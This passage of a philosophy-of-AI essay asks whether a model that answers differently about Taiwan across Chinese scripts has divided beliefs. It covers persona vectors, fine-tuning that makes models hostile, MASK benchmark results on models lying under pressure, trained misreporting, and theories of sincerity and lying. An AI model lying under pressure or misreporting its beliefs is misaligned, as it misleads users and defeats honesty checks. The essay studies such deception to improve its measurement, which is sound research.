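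These cases all required reasoning. Bolt's training data presumably included many texts about Taiwan's status, so it may answer questions about it without reasoning, and chance differences in reasoning may matter less. A researcher could check this by sampling five chains of reasoning in Chinese and five in English about the same claim, then sampling five answers after each. If the average answers ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 in both languages, the contrary answers would look like a disagreement among instances that had reasoned differently. If the averages were all near 0.9 in Chinese and near 0.1 in English, the difference would be a consistent effect of the weights, which an explanation based on single instances would not account for.

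### Personas as directions in the activations

A single instance can also be inconsistent. Beckmann and Butlin note that a user can sometimes push a model into behaving as if it had acquired a new character halfway through a conversation. This gives them a reason to consider personas as the holders of beliefs. They define a persona as a stable profile of broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that a researcher can recognise when it recurs.

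The first evidence for personas came by accident, when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to give hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code. In a related experiment, training on a command that deletes files led a model to say that it would invite Hitler to dinner. Such training can't have taught a model new opinions about Hitler. The weights probably already contained the means to produce a villain's answers, and the training made those answers more likely.

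Several groups then found what had changed inside the models. Persona vectors are directions, or fixed patterns of change in a layer's activations, that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding the malice vector makes the model hostile, and subtracting it reduces the hostility. This works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, which fits the idea that the persona is set early and selects what follows.

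As Beckmann and Butlin report, Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped a larger range of characters. They had three open models answer questions as each of 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost", and averaged the activations for each. Four directions captured 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction that captured the most variation ran from helpful roles such as teacher and librarian to ghosts and demons. When a long conversation led a model to claim that it was conscious, its activations drifted away from the helpful end. The claims disappeared when the researchers stopped the drift.

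Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on such a conversation with Qwen 3 32B. Without changing the text, they shifted the keys and values stored at the model's own earlier tokens by about 15% towards the helpful assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. An instance thus seems to keep its persona partly by attending to its own earlier internal states, although the experiment is preliminary and covers only one model.

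This is good evidence that character has an identifiable cause inside a model, but weaker evidence for separate believers. Minds with different values can share nearly all their beliefs. Two neighbours who disagree about politics can still agree on where the post office is. Beckmann and Butlin themselves suggest that personas largely share the same machinery.

The finding more relevant to contrary answers is that a direction representing whether a claim is true also depends on the persona, so the same model could represent a claim as true for one character and false for another. But Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that asking a model to play a historical figure left its representations of truth largely intact, while the training that makes models hostile changed those representations more.

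A Beijing official in Bolt could be a role the model plays or a separate believer. If Simplified characters only lead the model to play a role, its representation of Taiwan's status should stay the same in both scripts, and the state position would just be part of the role. If the representation changed too, a separate believer would be more plausible, but so would a fragment of the model's own beliefs.

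None of the personas that Beckmann and Butlin describe is of this sort. They find partial evidence for at least three: the helpful assistant, the villain and the character that claims to be conscious. Ko's scores for Bolt also count somewhat against the idea of a loyal official persona. When the script changed from Traditional to Simplified, Bolt's answers moved much further towards Beijing's position on sovereignty than on the killings of 1989. If a loyal official had taken over the conversation, the answers should have moved sharply on both subjects. However, the 1989 average is based on only three pairs of statements.

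### Two ways to count personas

Beckmann and Butlin develop two views from this evidence. On the instance-persona view, a believer is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. If the conversation switches from the assistant persona to a villain, then on this view one mind has replaced another. The advantage is that each believer behaves coherently enough for us to explain and predict what it does.

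Memory is a difficulty for the instance-persona view. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and hard to deal with after an iron rod went through his skull, and his friends said that he was "no longer Gage". But he remembered his earlier life, and most people still think that one man lived through the accident. A new persona likewise has access to everything that attention stored under the old one, so on the instance-persona view a mind can begin with another mind's memories.

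On the model-persona view, a believer is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce its behaviour whenever a given persona is active. One helpful assistant can then be present in thousands of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin describe a user who grows attached to a character over a long conversation, loses her account, and later coaxes the same character out of the same model. It is natural to say that she has, to some extent, found it again. The main objection is that nothing, including memories and plans, passes from one conversation to another, so only similar character and shared mechanisms unite the believer.

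This view also allows one persona to believe a claim and its denial. Suppose two users, in separate conversations, tell the same persona conflicting things about an event that happened after the model's training data ended. Beckmann and Butlin compare the conversations to branches that grow from one starting point. They find contrary beliefs in different branches no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

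That answer does not cover Bolt's case. Its two conversations contained no conflicting reports about Taiwan, and the question differed only in script. If the helpful assistant was active in both, its contrary answers came from what the model had learned before either conversation. On the model-persona view, this is one believer with divided beliefs, much like Lewis.

### One model, two languages

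Suppose that a model gives the state position in Chinese and a contrary answer in English, and that each answer expresses a belief. The number of believers then depends on whether the beliefs belong to the model, the conversation or the persona.

| Candidate | Answers in two separate conversations | Answers in one conversation that changes language |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One divided believer | One divided believer |
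| Instance | Two believers, who disagree | One believer, divided or changing its mind |
| Thread | Two believers, who disagree | One believer, even if the service changes models |
| Instance-persona | Two believers, who disagree | One believer if the persona stays the same, otherwise two |
| Model-persona | One divided believer if the persona is the same, otherwise two | The same as for separate conversations |

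Fragmented belief could apply most widely if the beliefs belong to the weights. If they belong to a model-persona, it could apply whenever both answers come from the same character. If they belong to an instance or a thread, it seems to be ruled out for contrary answers from separate conversations, which is where users usually notice them.

But an instance can be divided without ever giving contradictory answers. An instance that has spoken only English may already be disposed to give the state position as soon as the user switches to Chinese, just as Lewis had both sets of dispositions wherever he stood. It would then be odd to call the Chinese answer a change of mind. If two instances both have this pair of dispositions, they are divided in the same way, and calling them two people who disagree would miss what they have in common. Someone who takes the instance to be the believer can therefore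 accept fragmentation, but she has to test it by changing the language within a conversation, because contrary answers in separate conversations are not enough.

The instance-persona view allows the same reply only if the persona stays the same when the language changes. Researchers could test this by tracking the model's position along known persona directions as the user switches languages. If the model stayed close to the helpful assistant persona but its answer still reversed, a change of persona would be a much less plausible explanation, though an unmapped persona could still be responsible.

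What it means to reconcile the two answers also depends on what we take the believer to be. Suppose an instance sees both answers and, as Lewis did about Princeton, settles on a third view, which it keeps to in both languages. The weights have not changed, so another user who opens a new conversation in Chinese will get the state position again, and a third who shows the model both answers may see it settle on Beijing's claim instead.

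If the beliefs belong to the weights, no conversation can end their fragmentation, and only further training could. The conclusion an instance reaches after seeing both answers shows only how the weights respond when a context contains both, which adds one row to their access table. The same holds for a persona that spans many conversations, because the conversations in which the two answers never appeared together are unaffected.

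## How the MASK honesty benchmark treats a model without a settled belief

To catch a model lying, a researcher needs to know what it believes, whether that belief belongs to the weights, an instance or a persona. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets the belief by asking the model when it has no obvious reason to lie, then puts the model under pressure and checks whether its answer changes. This works if the model has one belief, but it is less clear what the test measures if the model has two.

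### Asking with and without pressure

MASK has 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 and held back 500 to detect models that do well only because their developers tuned them to the public ones. Each example starts with a proposition that can take different values, along with its correct value. For "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", the correct value is "was", because the rate was 11.4%.

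The example also has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false. People wrote these prompts to resemble real work, such as drafting a press statement. Some ask the model to invent a statistic, continue a draft that contains a falsehood or stand by a false answer it gave earlier. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim there is new evidence, because such a claim might change an honest model's belief. They also left out obvious fiction and subjects whose right answer is widely debated.

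To find the model's belief, MASK replaces the pressure prompt with neutral questions and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model gets the same direct question three times. If the proposition has two possible values, it also gets two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the first. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and records which value the reply commits to, if any. A reply such as "some people say" commits to none. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated final verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

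A model lies if its answer under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the correct value. A model that says 11.4% when asked neutrally and 4% in a press statement has an accurate belief but has lied. If it says 4% both times, it is honest but wrong. The definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead, but Ren and colleagues do not test for this and instead rely on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

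A MASK verdict covers only one proposition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that a language model that read the whole transcript often found lies in transcripts that MASK labels honest. In one example, the user says only "Hi!", but the proposition is about whether a church's staff know of rodents in the building. According to the paper, this is a smaller problem when researchers use MASK to compare how often different models lie, which is its main purpose.

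### Results from early 2025 and later

Ren and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier. The table gives percentages for six of them. The "neither" column is 100 minus the first two columns, and combines evasions under pressure with cases where the model showed no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
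| DeepSeek R1 | 24.7 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run, the lying rate rose to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.0% for GPT-4o. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (correlation −0.60).

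Some later models do far better. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, gives Claude Sonnet 4 an honesty score (the percentage of examples on which a model did not lie) of 95% when it reasons before answering, compared with 57% for R1. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model), gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports tests of seven newer models. Most fit the earlier pattern relating size to honesty or were less honest than it predicts, but two were much more honest than their size would suggest.

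The scoring rules can also change. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, but on a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic's account, reports that an earlier xAI model scored 71.9%, above the company's limit of 50%. The two figures come from different models and grading rules, so the gap doesn't measure how much more honest xAI's models have become.

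### When the neutral answers disagree

If the neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief about the proposition, so by their definition its answer under pressure is not a lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a later copy of the leaderboard, notes that a model's honesty score therefore rises when its beliefs are unclear.

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, shows how large this effect can be. It has an accurate belief on only 23% of examples, yet its honesty score of 86.9% is the highest in the paper's full table. To address this problem, Ren and colleagues recalculated the correlation between model size and honesty without the examples on which a model had no belief. Larger models still scored worse, but the correlation was weaker.

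The paper's table does not show how many examples this rule affects. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25 to 35% of answers. According to the replication project, a missing belief counts as inaccurate, so missing beliefs can account for no more than the inaccurate share. They therefore make up at most 17.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.4% for R1, but could make up as much as 77% for Llama 3.2 1B. These percentages exclude examples in which the pressure prompt supplies the facts. Such examples have no neutral questions, and the public set contains 274 of them.

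A model also fails the check more often when more answers have to match. If a model says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, three independent answers will match in 73% of runs and five in 59%. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the test, lets users set the number of repetitions. Users who raise this number will find fewer beliefs and, other things equal, fewer lies.

A model with two contrary beliefs can easily pass the check, because all of the neutral questions come from the same kind of situation. Ko measured Bolt's probability of answering "yes" on whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC as 0.97 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. If each answer independently followed these probabilities, three answers would all be "yes" 91% of the time in Simplified and all be "no" 83% of the time in Traditional, so researchers using different scripts would usually record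 opposite beliefs. Bolt's answer on PRC jurisdiction in Simplified characters was less firm, at 0.67, so three answers would disagree about two-thirds of the time, and the researcher would usually record no belief.

### One political item, scored twice

MASK would exclude the question of whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC, because the answer is widely disputed. It is easier to verify which government runs Taiwan day to day. A proposition that tests this is "The PRC government {does/does not} administer Taiwan", whose correct value is "does not". This item and the answers below are invented.

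The pressure prompt, in Simplified Chinese, makes the model an assistant to a Shanghai travel agency. The owner wants leaflets that will not annoy customers and asks for a paragraph on how Taiwan is run. The model writes that the PRC government administers Taiwan.

First, a researcher asks the neutral questions in English. All three times, the model answers that the PRC does not administer Taiwan, and adds that Taiwan's own government issues passports in Taipei and collects income tax in Kaohsiung. Because the answers agree, she records the first claim as the model's belief. The leaflet contradicts that belief, so she scores it as a lie.

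A second researcher asks the same five questions in Simplified Chinese. The model answers three times that the PRC administers Taiwan, and also says that the PRC issues the passports and collects the tax. These answers agree with each other too, so he records the opposite belief. The leaflet matches that belief, so he scores the model as honest.

| Language of the neutral questions | Belief recorded | Score for the leaflet | Score for the belief |
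|---|---|---|---|
| English | The PRC does not administer Taiwan | Lie | Accurate |
| Simplified Chinese | The PRC administers Taiwan | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Both, pooled | None | Neither | Counts as inaccurate |

The leaflet is the same in every row. Both researchers applied the procedure correctly, but they disagree about whether the leaflet was a lie because they asked their neutral questions in different languages.

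The related questions offer some protection against mistaking a memorised sentence for a belief. If the model had only memorised a sentence about the PRC administering Taiwan, and said in Chinese that Taiwan's own government collects the tax, the second researcher would have found a conflict and recorded no belief. But he can't detect a split between languages if he asks all the questions in one language.

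Ren and colleagues print their prompts in English, so the published scores do not mix languages in this way. The same problem could still arise within English, because a pressure prompt usually differs from a neutral question in more than the pressure it applies. It may also give the model a job, a long document or an employer with opinions. If one of those features makes the model draw on another fragment of its beliefs, the answer will change even though the pressure had no effect, and the researcher will record a lie.

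### Does a neutral question reveal the belief?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is not under direct pressure to lie, provided that related answers are consistent with it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, says the neutral prompts get a model to display its "true knowledge". Both assume that the model has a single belief to report once the pressure is removed.

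The main argument for this approach is that a belief should guide behaviour widely, and a model's answer to a plain question often indicates which belief does. In Ren and colleagues' example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. Smolin and Wilder found something similar in their strongest models, where a directly reported probability carried most of the information about the model's other choices. If one belief guides nearly everything a model does and a contrary answer appears only in a few situations, it is reasonable to prioritise that belief and ask what caused the exceptions. For Bolt, this would favour the belief it expresses in English and Traditional characters, since only Simplified characters produce the other answer.

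Ren and colleagues also followed up GPT-4o's answers under pressure with a question designed to remove the pressure. The model's reports of whether it had lied agreed with their scores in 83.6% of cases. This agreement seems to give the assumption only limited support, because the follow-up is another neutral question. It shows that two neutral questions give similar results, but not that a question in another language would do the same.

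The argument against giving the neutral answer priority is that every question is asked in some language, by someone, for some purpose, even when there is no pressure. The neutral question is one row among others in an access table, and nothing about that row makes its information the believer's real view. For example, Elga and Rayo's cyclist misdescribes how she turns a corner even though she is under no pressure.

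It is also hard to say which belief guides most of a model's behaviour. Suppose a company offers one model through two apps, and 90% of conversations are in Chinese on the first and in English on the second. If we count conversations, the state position guides most of the model's behaviour on the first app and the contrary answer guides most of it on the second, even though both apps use the same weights. We could count kinds of situation instead, but the result would depend on how finely we divide them, which is the same problem access tables had.

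MASK can also misjudge a model whose developer has trained it to misreport its beliefs. R1 gives Beijing's position on Taiwan even when people ask ordinary questions without pressure. MASK would record that position as R1's belief based on its answers to neutral questions, and would score R1 as honest when it repeated the position under pressure, whether or not R1 believed it. If R1 avoided the subject under pressure, MASK would not score it as lying either. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators acknowledge that they count lies of omission as evasions.

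These objections matter less for a question like the US poverty rate, where no government requires a particular answer and there is little reason to expect the model's belief to be split. The assumption is weakest where training text or regulation ties different answers to different situations. For those questions, a neutral prompt measures what the model says in one condition, and the researcher needs further evidence before calling that answer the model's belief.

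### What a test for divided beliefs would record

A test that allowed for divided beliefs would compare neutral and pressured answers, as MASK does, but separately in each condition, such as English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. The researcher would choose the conditions in advance and give the model both the neutral questions and the pressure prompt in each.

In the leaflet example, she would then find that the model gave the same answer in Simplified Chinese with and without pressure. Suppose its English answer changed from "does not" to "does" under pressure. She could report that pressure changed the English answer and that the model gave the Chinese answer even without pressure. MASK's single score cannot separate these two findings.

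She would also have to record how often the model gave each answer, because a rule that requires every answer to match treats a model that says "yes" 67% of the time much like one that answers at random. She would need separate counts for four outcomes: the model evades the question, it contradicts itself within one condition, it gives the same answer in every condition, or it consistently gives one answer in one condition and the opposite answer in another. MASK combines the first two and cannot detect the last.

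An evaluator could publish the lie rate under each choice of neutral question. Suppose a model, pressured in Chinese, states Beijing's position on all 100 political items. Asked neutrally, it contradicts that position on 40 items in English and on 5 in Chinese. The lie rate is 40% measured against the English answers and 5% against the Chinese answers, and readers should see both.

A researcher would need to check the judge in each language, because errors in reading Chinese replies could look like a split in the model's beliefs. She would also need to make the usual comparison with subjects on which no state has a position.

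Even with this fuller record, a researcher could not distinguish a model with divided beliefs from one that has a single belief and misreports it when answering in Chinese. To do that, the researcher would still have to add tasks that depend on the claim, such as writing software that sends Taiwanese taxpayers to the right office.

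## Whether a speaker with divided beliefs is sincere, dishonest or neither

If further tests showed that Bolt has divided beliefs about Taiwan, then when it gave the state position in Simplified characters, it would be expressing one of its beliefs and contradicting another. Whether the answer was sincere would depend on which of the two beliefs a sincere statement has to express.

### What a sincere statement has to express

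On the usual account, which the philosopher John Searle set out in 1969, a statement is sincere if the speaker has the state of mind that it expresses. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention, and "thanks" expresses gratitude. So someone who says it is raining is sincere if and only if she believes it is.

Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, tests this account on people who are wrong about their own minds. One man mistakenly believes he likes cherries and says so when asked. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes she doesn't. She wants to sabotage an ice-cream factory whose guards admit only people who love vanilla, so she tells them she does. On the usual account, Sara is sincere and the man is not. Eriksson finds the opposite more natural, though he grants that people's intuitions about such cases differ radically.

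The philosopher Michael Ridge avoids this result by making sincerity depend on what speakers believe about themselves. On his account, a statement is sincere if the speaker believes she has the state of mind she believes it expresses. The man with the cherries then counts as sincere and Sara does not. D. H. Mellor had earlier made a similar proposal, that assertions are sincere when people say what they believe they believe.

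According to a review of Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stokke holds that someone who says one thing while consciously believing the opposite is insincere, even if her unconscious beliefs partly support what she says. The reviewer's explanation is that we can hold people responsible for their conscious beliefs and motives. Unnsteinsson disagrees in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, arguing that unconscious states can also determine what a speaker expresses and whether she is sincere.

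Bernard Williams described sincerity at its most basic as "simply openness, a lack of inhibition". A sincere speaker simply says what she believes, while an insincere one has to adjust what she says. Eriksson replies that unguarded speech can fail to express what someone believes. A man may say without hesitation that his girlfriend is faithful although he knows, at some level, that she isn't. A person who thinks hard before answering can also be sincere.

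### Lewis answers a question about the railroad

Someone on the train asks Lewis which way the railroad runs, and he says north-south. One fragment of his beliefs contains that claim, he takes himself to believe it, nothing he is conscious of counts against it, and he isn't holding anything back. He is sincere on all of these accounts. If someone on Nassau Street asked the same question and he said the railroad ran roughly east-west, like the street, he would also be sincere.

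The accounts disagree when Lewis wants to mislead. Suppose he is on Nassau Street, in a treasure hunt, and a rival asks him which way the railroad runs. Lewis is thinking of it as running east-west, but he says "north-south" to mislead the rival. By his own rule, he also believes what he says, because his railroad fragment contains it. If we combine that rule with the usual account, his statement is sincere, as in Sara's case. For Ridge, Stokke and Williams, Lewis is insincere, because he doesn't take himself to believe what he says, consciously believes the opposite and has adjusted his answer.

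The stricter rule, which requires every fragment to agree, counts too few answers as sincere. Under it, Lewis has no belief about which way the railroad runs, so even his helpful answer on the train is not sincere.

Both problems disappear if a sincere statement has to express the belief the speaker is using when she makes it. On the train, Lewis uses the belief that the railroad runs north-south and states it. In the treasure hunt, he uses the belief that it runs east-west to choose a misleading answer. Egan seems to understand sincerity this way. He calls the advice of Ron, the chess player, "sincere but terrible", although Ron is using better information to choose his own moves at the same moment.

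### Bolt answers in Simplified characters

If one of Bolt's fragments contains the claim that Taiwan belongs to the PRC, and Bolt uses that fragment when it gives the state position, its answer is sincere in this sense. The other accounts are harder to apply to a model.

To apply Ridge's account, we would need to know what Bolt believes about its own beliefs. A researcher could ask in Simplified characters whether it believes what it has just said, but its reply would probably come from the same fragment. Training may also teach a model to say that it is an AI and has no beliefs. If the model came to believe this, none of its assertions would be sincere on Ridge's account, not even that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The same would be true of a philosopher who had convinced herself that beliefs do not exist. It seems wrong that adopting a theory of the mind could make people insincere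 about geography, so this may be a reason to doubt Ridge's account in general.

Nobody knows whether language models have conscious states. If Bolt has none, it cannot consciously believe the opposite of what it says, so it would never count as insincere under Stokke's test, even if it had learned to misreport in training. The nearest substitute for conscious belief is probably the information the model can use in the current conversation. A fragment that Simplified characters do not make available would then not affect whether the answer was sincere.

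Williams's account is easy to apply but can mislead us about models. A person who hides what she thinks usually makes some effort as she speaks, but training may have adjusted a model's answers months before the conversation. R1 gave its standard political replies without the reasoning it normally writes first. By Williams's test, these could look like its most open answers, even though they are the ones its developers had the most reason to train.

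### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. If models use assertions the same way, that would be some reason to hold their statements to a standard of sincerity.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of Moore's kind, built from 200 everyday claims. Each model judged whether a fictional speaker called Robin was making sense. The models accepted coherent sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but that's okay", most often and contradictions, such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't", least often. Sentences of Moore's kind came in between, as they do when people make the same judgement. Rewording the sentences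 did not make the models accept them more often.

In another version, a teacher asked Robin to read aloud from a worksheet that said the side gate was closed, and then to add her own comment. Robin commented that she didn't believe it. This setting raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For the coherent sentence, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points. Most of the models could therefore distinguish asserting something from reading it aloud.

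Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models made these judgements by thinking about what Robin would say. They described 12 situations and asked which sentences she might use in each. Most of the models had her assert only what she believed. For example, they had her say that a glass skywalk was unsafe if she still believed this after engineers had shown her it was safe. The researchers then asked the reverse, which situations could have led Robin to utter Moore's sentence. The models often chose situations in which they had said she wouldn't use it. When they reasoned first, they chose between 27% and 58% of those situations, depending on the model family. In their reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement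 on speakers.

Every question was about Robin, so this experiment did not measure whether the models' own assertions match their beliefs. A model could know that speakers should assert only what they believe and still assert things it does not believe. The experiment also used only templated English sentences about topics such as gates.

A researcher could adapt the idea by asking Bolt about Taiwan in Simplified characters and then asking whether it believes its answer. If Bolt said no, the two answers together would amount to Moore's sentence, which would suggest that it had been reciting the first. A yes would be less informative, because a model misreporting its beliefs could have learned that speakers are supposed to say yes.

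### Whether a divided speaker has lied

The familiar definition of lying as saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive goes back to Augustine. When Lewis says on the train that the railroad runs north-south, his other fragment implies that it doesn't. By his own rule, he both believes what he said and believes it to be false. He wants his listener to accept it, but he doesn't intend to deceive her, because the thought that it is false plays no part in what he is trying to do.

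Some philosophers add that a lie must be false. This condition would not rule out that Lewis lied, because the tracks run roughly northeast-southwest and both of his answers are wrong. It would mean that at most one of Bolt's two answers could be a lie, whatever happened inside the model. Stokke rejects the condition. He imagines a politician who tells the public that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction while believing intelligence reports that it has none. The reports turn out to be wrong and the weapons exist, but Stokke thinks the politician still lied. Eriksson says of a similar case that the speaker tried to lie and failed.

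Stokke also drops the intention to deceive from the definition of lying, because of bald-faced lies. In one of the *Godfather* films, a witness named Pentangeli tells a court that he never knew any godfather, although everyone present knows that he did. He isn't trying to convince anyone, but wants the court to accept the statement officially so that the godfather goes free and leaves Pentangeli's family alone. In Stokke's definition, a liar says something she believes to be false and proposes that everyone in the conversation treat it as accepted.

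If beliefs in any of Lewis's fragments count, his well-meant directions on the train would be a lie, because he proposes that his listener accept a claim that contradicts a belief in one of those fragments.

| Definition of lying | If a belief in any fragment counts | If only the belief in use counts |
|---|---|---|
| Says what he believes false, intending to deceive | No lie, because he doesn't intend to deceive | No lie |
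| The same, and the claim is false | No lie, for the same reason | No lie |
| Says what he believes false and proposes that others accept it | Lie | No lie |

Stokke could avoid this result by counting only conscious beliefs, as he does for insincerity. Elga and Rayo give a separate reason not to count every fragment. They describe someone who knows the word "dreamt" but can't complete a crossword entry that ends in "MT". The row of her access table for the crossword gives a low probability to the claim that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. If a single row were enough for belief, she would believe both this claim and its denial. If she told a child the next day how to spell "dreamt", she would then be saying something she believed to be false, which is absurd.

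### When the separation has a motive

Lewis gained nothing from keeping his beliefs about Princeton apart. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described a kind of self-deception that has a similar structure but also a motive. In his example, Carlos has good reason to think that he will fail his driving test. The thought is painful, so he comes to believe that he will pass. He still believes that he is likely to fail, and that belief helps sustain the more comfortable one. A boundary in his mind keeps him from weighing the two together.

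Davidson's account is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers disagree about whether self-deception is intentional, whether it involves belief and whether people are responsible for it.

If Carlos told a friend that he would pass, he could be as sincere as Lewis was on the train. He would believe it, take himself to believe it and say it without hesitation. But if the friend planned a holiday around Carlos driving, she would have a complaint against him that a tourist misdirected by Lewis would not have, since Carlos was wrong because he avoided evidence for a conclusion he disliked. He would not have lied, but avoiding the evidence is close enough to dishonesty that we would trust him less on other subjects where he had something to lose.

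One way to tell the two kinds of separation apart is to confront the speaker with the contradiction. Lewis would probably welcome a map that showed his mistake, while Carlos would probably change the subject. A researcher could show a model its own contradictions about both neutral facts and politics. If it reconciled the neutral ones and avoided only the political ones, its beliefs might be separated for a reason. But it might instead have learned to refuse political topics, which wouldn't require contrary beliefs.

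It is also unclear whose motive this would be. If developers gave low ratings to answers that compared the PRC's claim with Taiwan's, training would teach the model to avoid the comparison, whether or not the model wanted anything. The motive for the separation would then be the developers'. In Bolt's case, training on two bodies of text could have produced the split without anyone having a motive.

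### Whether speakers should bring their beliefs together

Elga and Rayo argue that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their beliefs more unified. In one of their examples, Dr. Watson can pay £5 for a bet that wins £100 if a long logical formula is true. The formula is a contradiction, but he doesn't see this at once. He works through it piece by piece, and what he learns at each step becomes available in every row of his access table. By the end, the formula has a probability of zero in every row, so he turns down the bet.

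For Elga and Rayo, deciding whether to think further is a choice like any other, so Watson should do it if it has the highest expected utility according to the beliefs he is using before he starts. This limits when Lewis is rationally required to check his answer. Suppose that sending a tourist the wrong way is 20 times as bad as the trouble of stopping to check, and that checking would reveal any mistake. Then he should check only if he thinks there is more than a 5% chance that he is wrong. If the chance of error is 2% according to his railroad fragment, he should just answer. The problem is that he then has no reason to check even if the fragment is mistaken. If the tourist mentions that Lewis gave a different answer on Nassau Street, his estimate of that chance goes up and he should stop to think.

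Watson's kind of thinking wouldn't be enough for Bolt either. It adds logical information, and two rows can match completely on logic while one has a probability of 0.9 for the claim that Taiwan belongs to the PRC and the other has 0.05. To resolve such a difference, the believer has to compare the grounds for each view.

Egan doubts that unified beliefs are always better than divided ones. A student whose philosophy class convinces her that there is no free will may do well to keep this belief out of her everyday decisions, because she couldn't plan anything if she took it seriously. Similarly, a driver in Baltimore doesn't need to use everything she knows about the streets of New Brunswick.

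A speaker who fails to bring her beliefs together is usually careless rather than dishonest. But Eriksson describes a more demanding kind of sincerity, which he calls a communicative virtue. The speaker must believe that she has the state of mind she takes her words to express, and must want the listener to believe this on the basis of what she says. She must not want him to think she has a state of mind that she thinks she lacks. She must also be properly justified in expressing it. The last condition addresses cases like that of a husband who has repeatedly promised to stop being unfaithful and has broken his word each time. He promises again and means it, but has no new reason to think he will succeed. Eriksson doubts that this promise is sincere in the demanding sense.

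A speaker who has never noticed a conflict in her beliefs is not dishonest, but one who notices it and hides it may be. If Lewis remembers what he said on Nassau Street and still states flatly that the railroad runs north-south, he presents as settled something he has reason to doubt, when he could easily say that he has given two different answers.

A model can meet this standard only within a conversation. If a user shows Bolt both of its answers, an honest reply would admit the conflict, but the next conversation starts fresh. Only the model's developers can compare thousands of its answers and retrain it.

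### Verdicts on the patterns

Several kinds of speaker can give contrary answers, and whether a model is sincere, dishonest or neither depends on which kind it is. The table gives the verdict that seems most defensible for each.

| Pattern | Are the answers sincere? | Is the speaker dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Divided belief | Yes, if each expresses the belief in use | No, unless it hides a conflict it has noticed |
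| One belief, with trained misreporting | The misreport is not | Yes, if it aims to mislead; otherwise it is unreliable |
| No stable belief | No, because there is no belief to express | It does not lie, but it shows indifference to truth if it sounds certain |
| Separate personas | Yes, if each persona states its own belief | No, unless it passes off a role as its own view |
| A split that follows who is asking | They can all be | Not in any single answer, but the split can still serve a deceiver |

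How to judge trained misreporting depends partly on what the listener expects. In *Problems of sincerity*, Moran (2005) imagines an examination in which a teacher asks a student about the causes of the American Civil War. The student repeats the account from the lectures, which played down slavery, although it did not convince him. Moran says the student speaks insincerely without trying to misinform anyone. Eriksson thinks the question of sincerity doesn't come up, because the teacher and student both know the student is there to show what he has learned.

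A model that gave Beijing's position to someone who wanted a summary of it would be like this student. But most people who ask R1 about Taiwan's status presumably want to know about Taiwan. They will take its answer as an assertion, and if R1 believes otherwise, it misinforms them. Whether it lies in Augustine's sense depends on whether it intends to deceive them, and training may have given it only a habit of answering this way. If training also changed what R1 takes itself to believe, it would be like the man with the cherries, who is sincere on Ridge's account but not on the usual one.

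A model with no stable belief is closest to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Stokke thinks bullshitters fundamentally lack concern for the question under discussion, since someone who carefully says only true things can still bullshit by ignoring what was asked. A model whose answer about Taiwan depends only on which words usually follow the question seems indifferent in Frankfurt's sense. Still, we blame people for indifference because they could have cared, and it isn't clear that a model could. A clearer fault is that the model sounds certain when it could have said that it didn't know.

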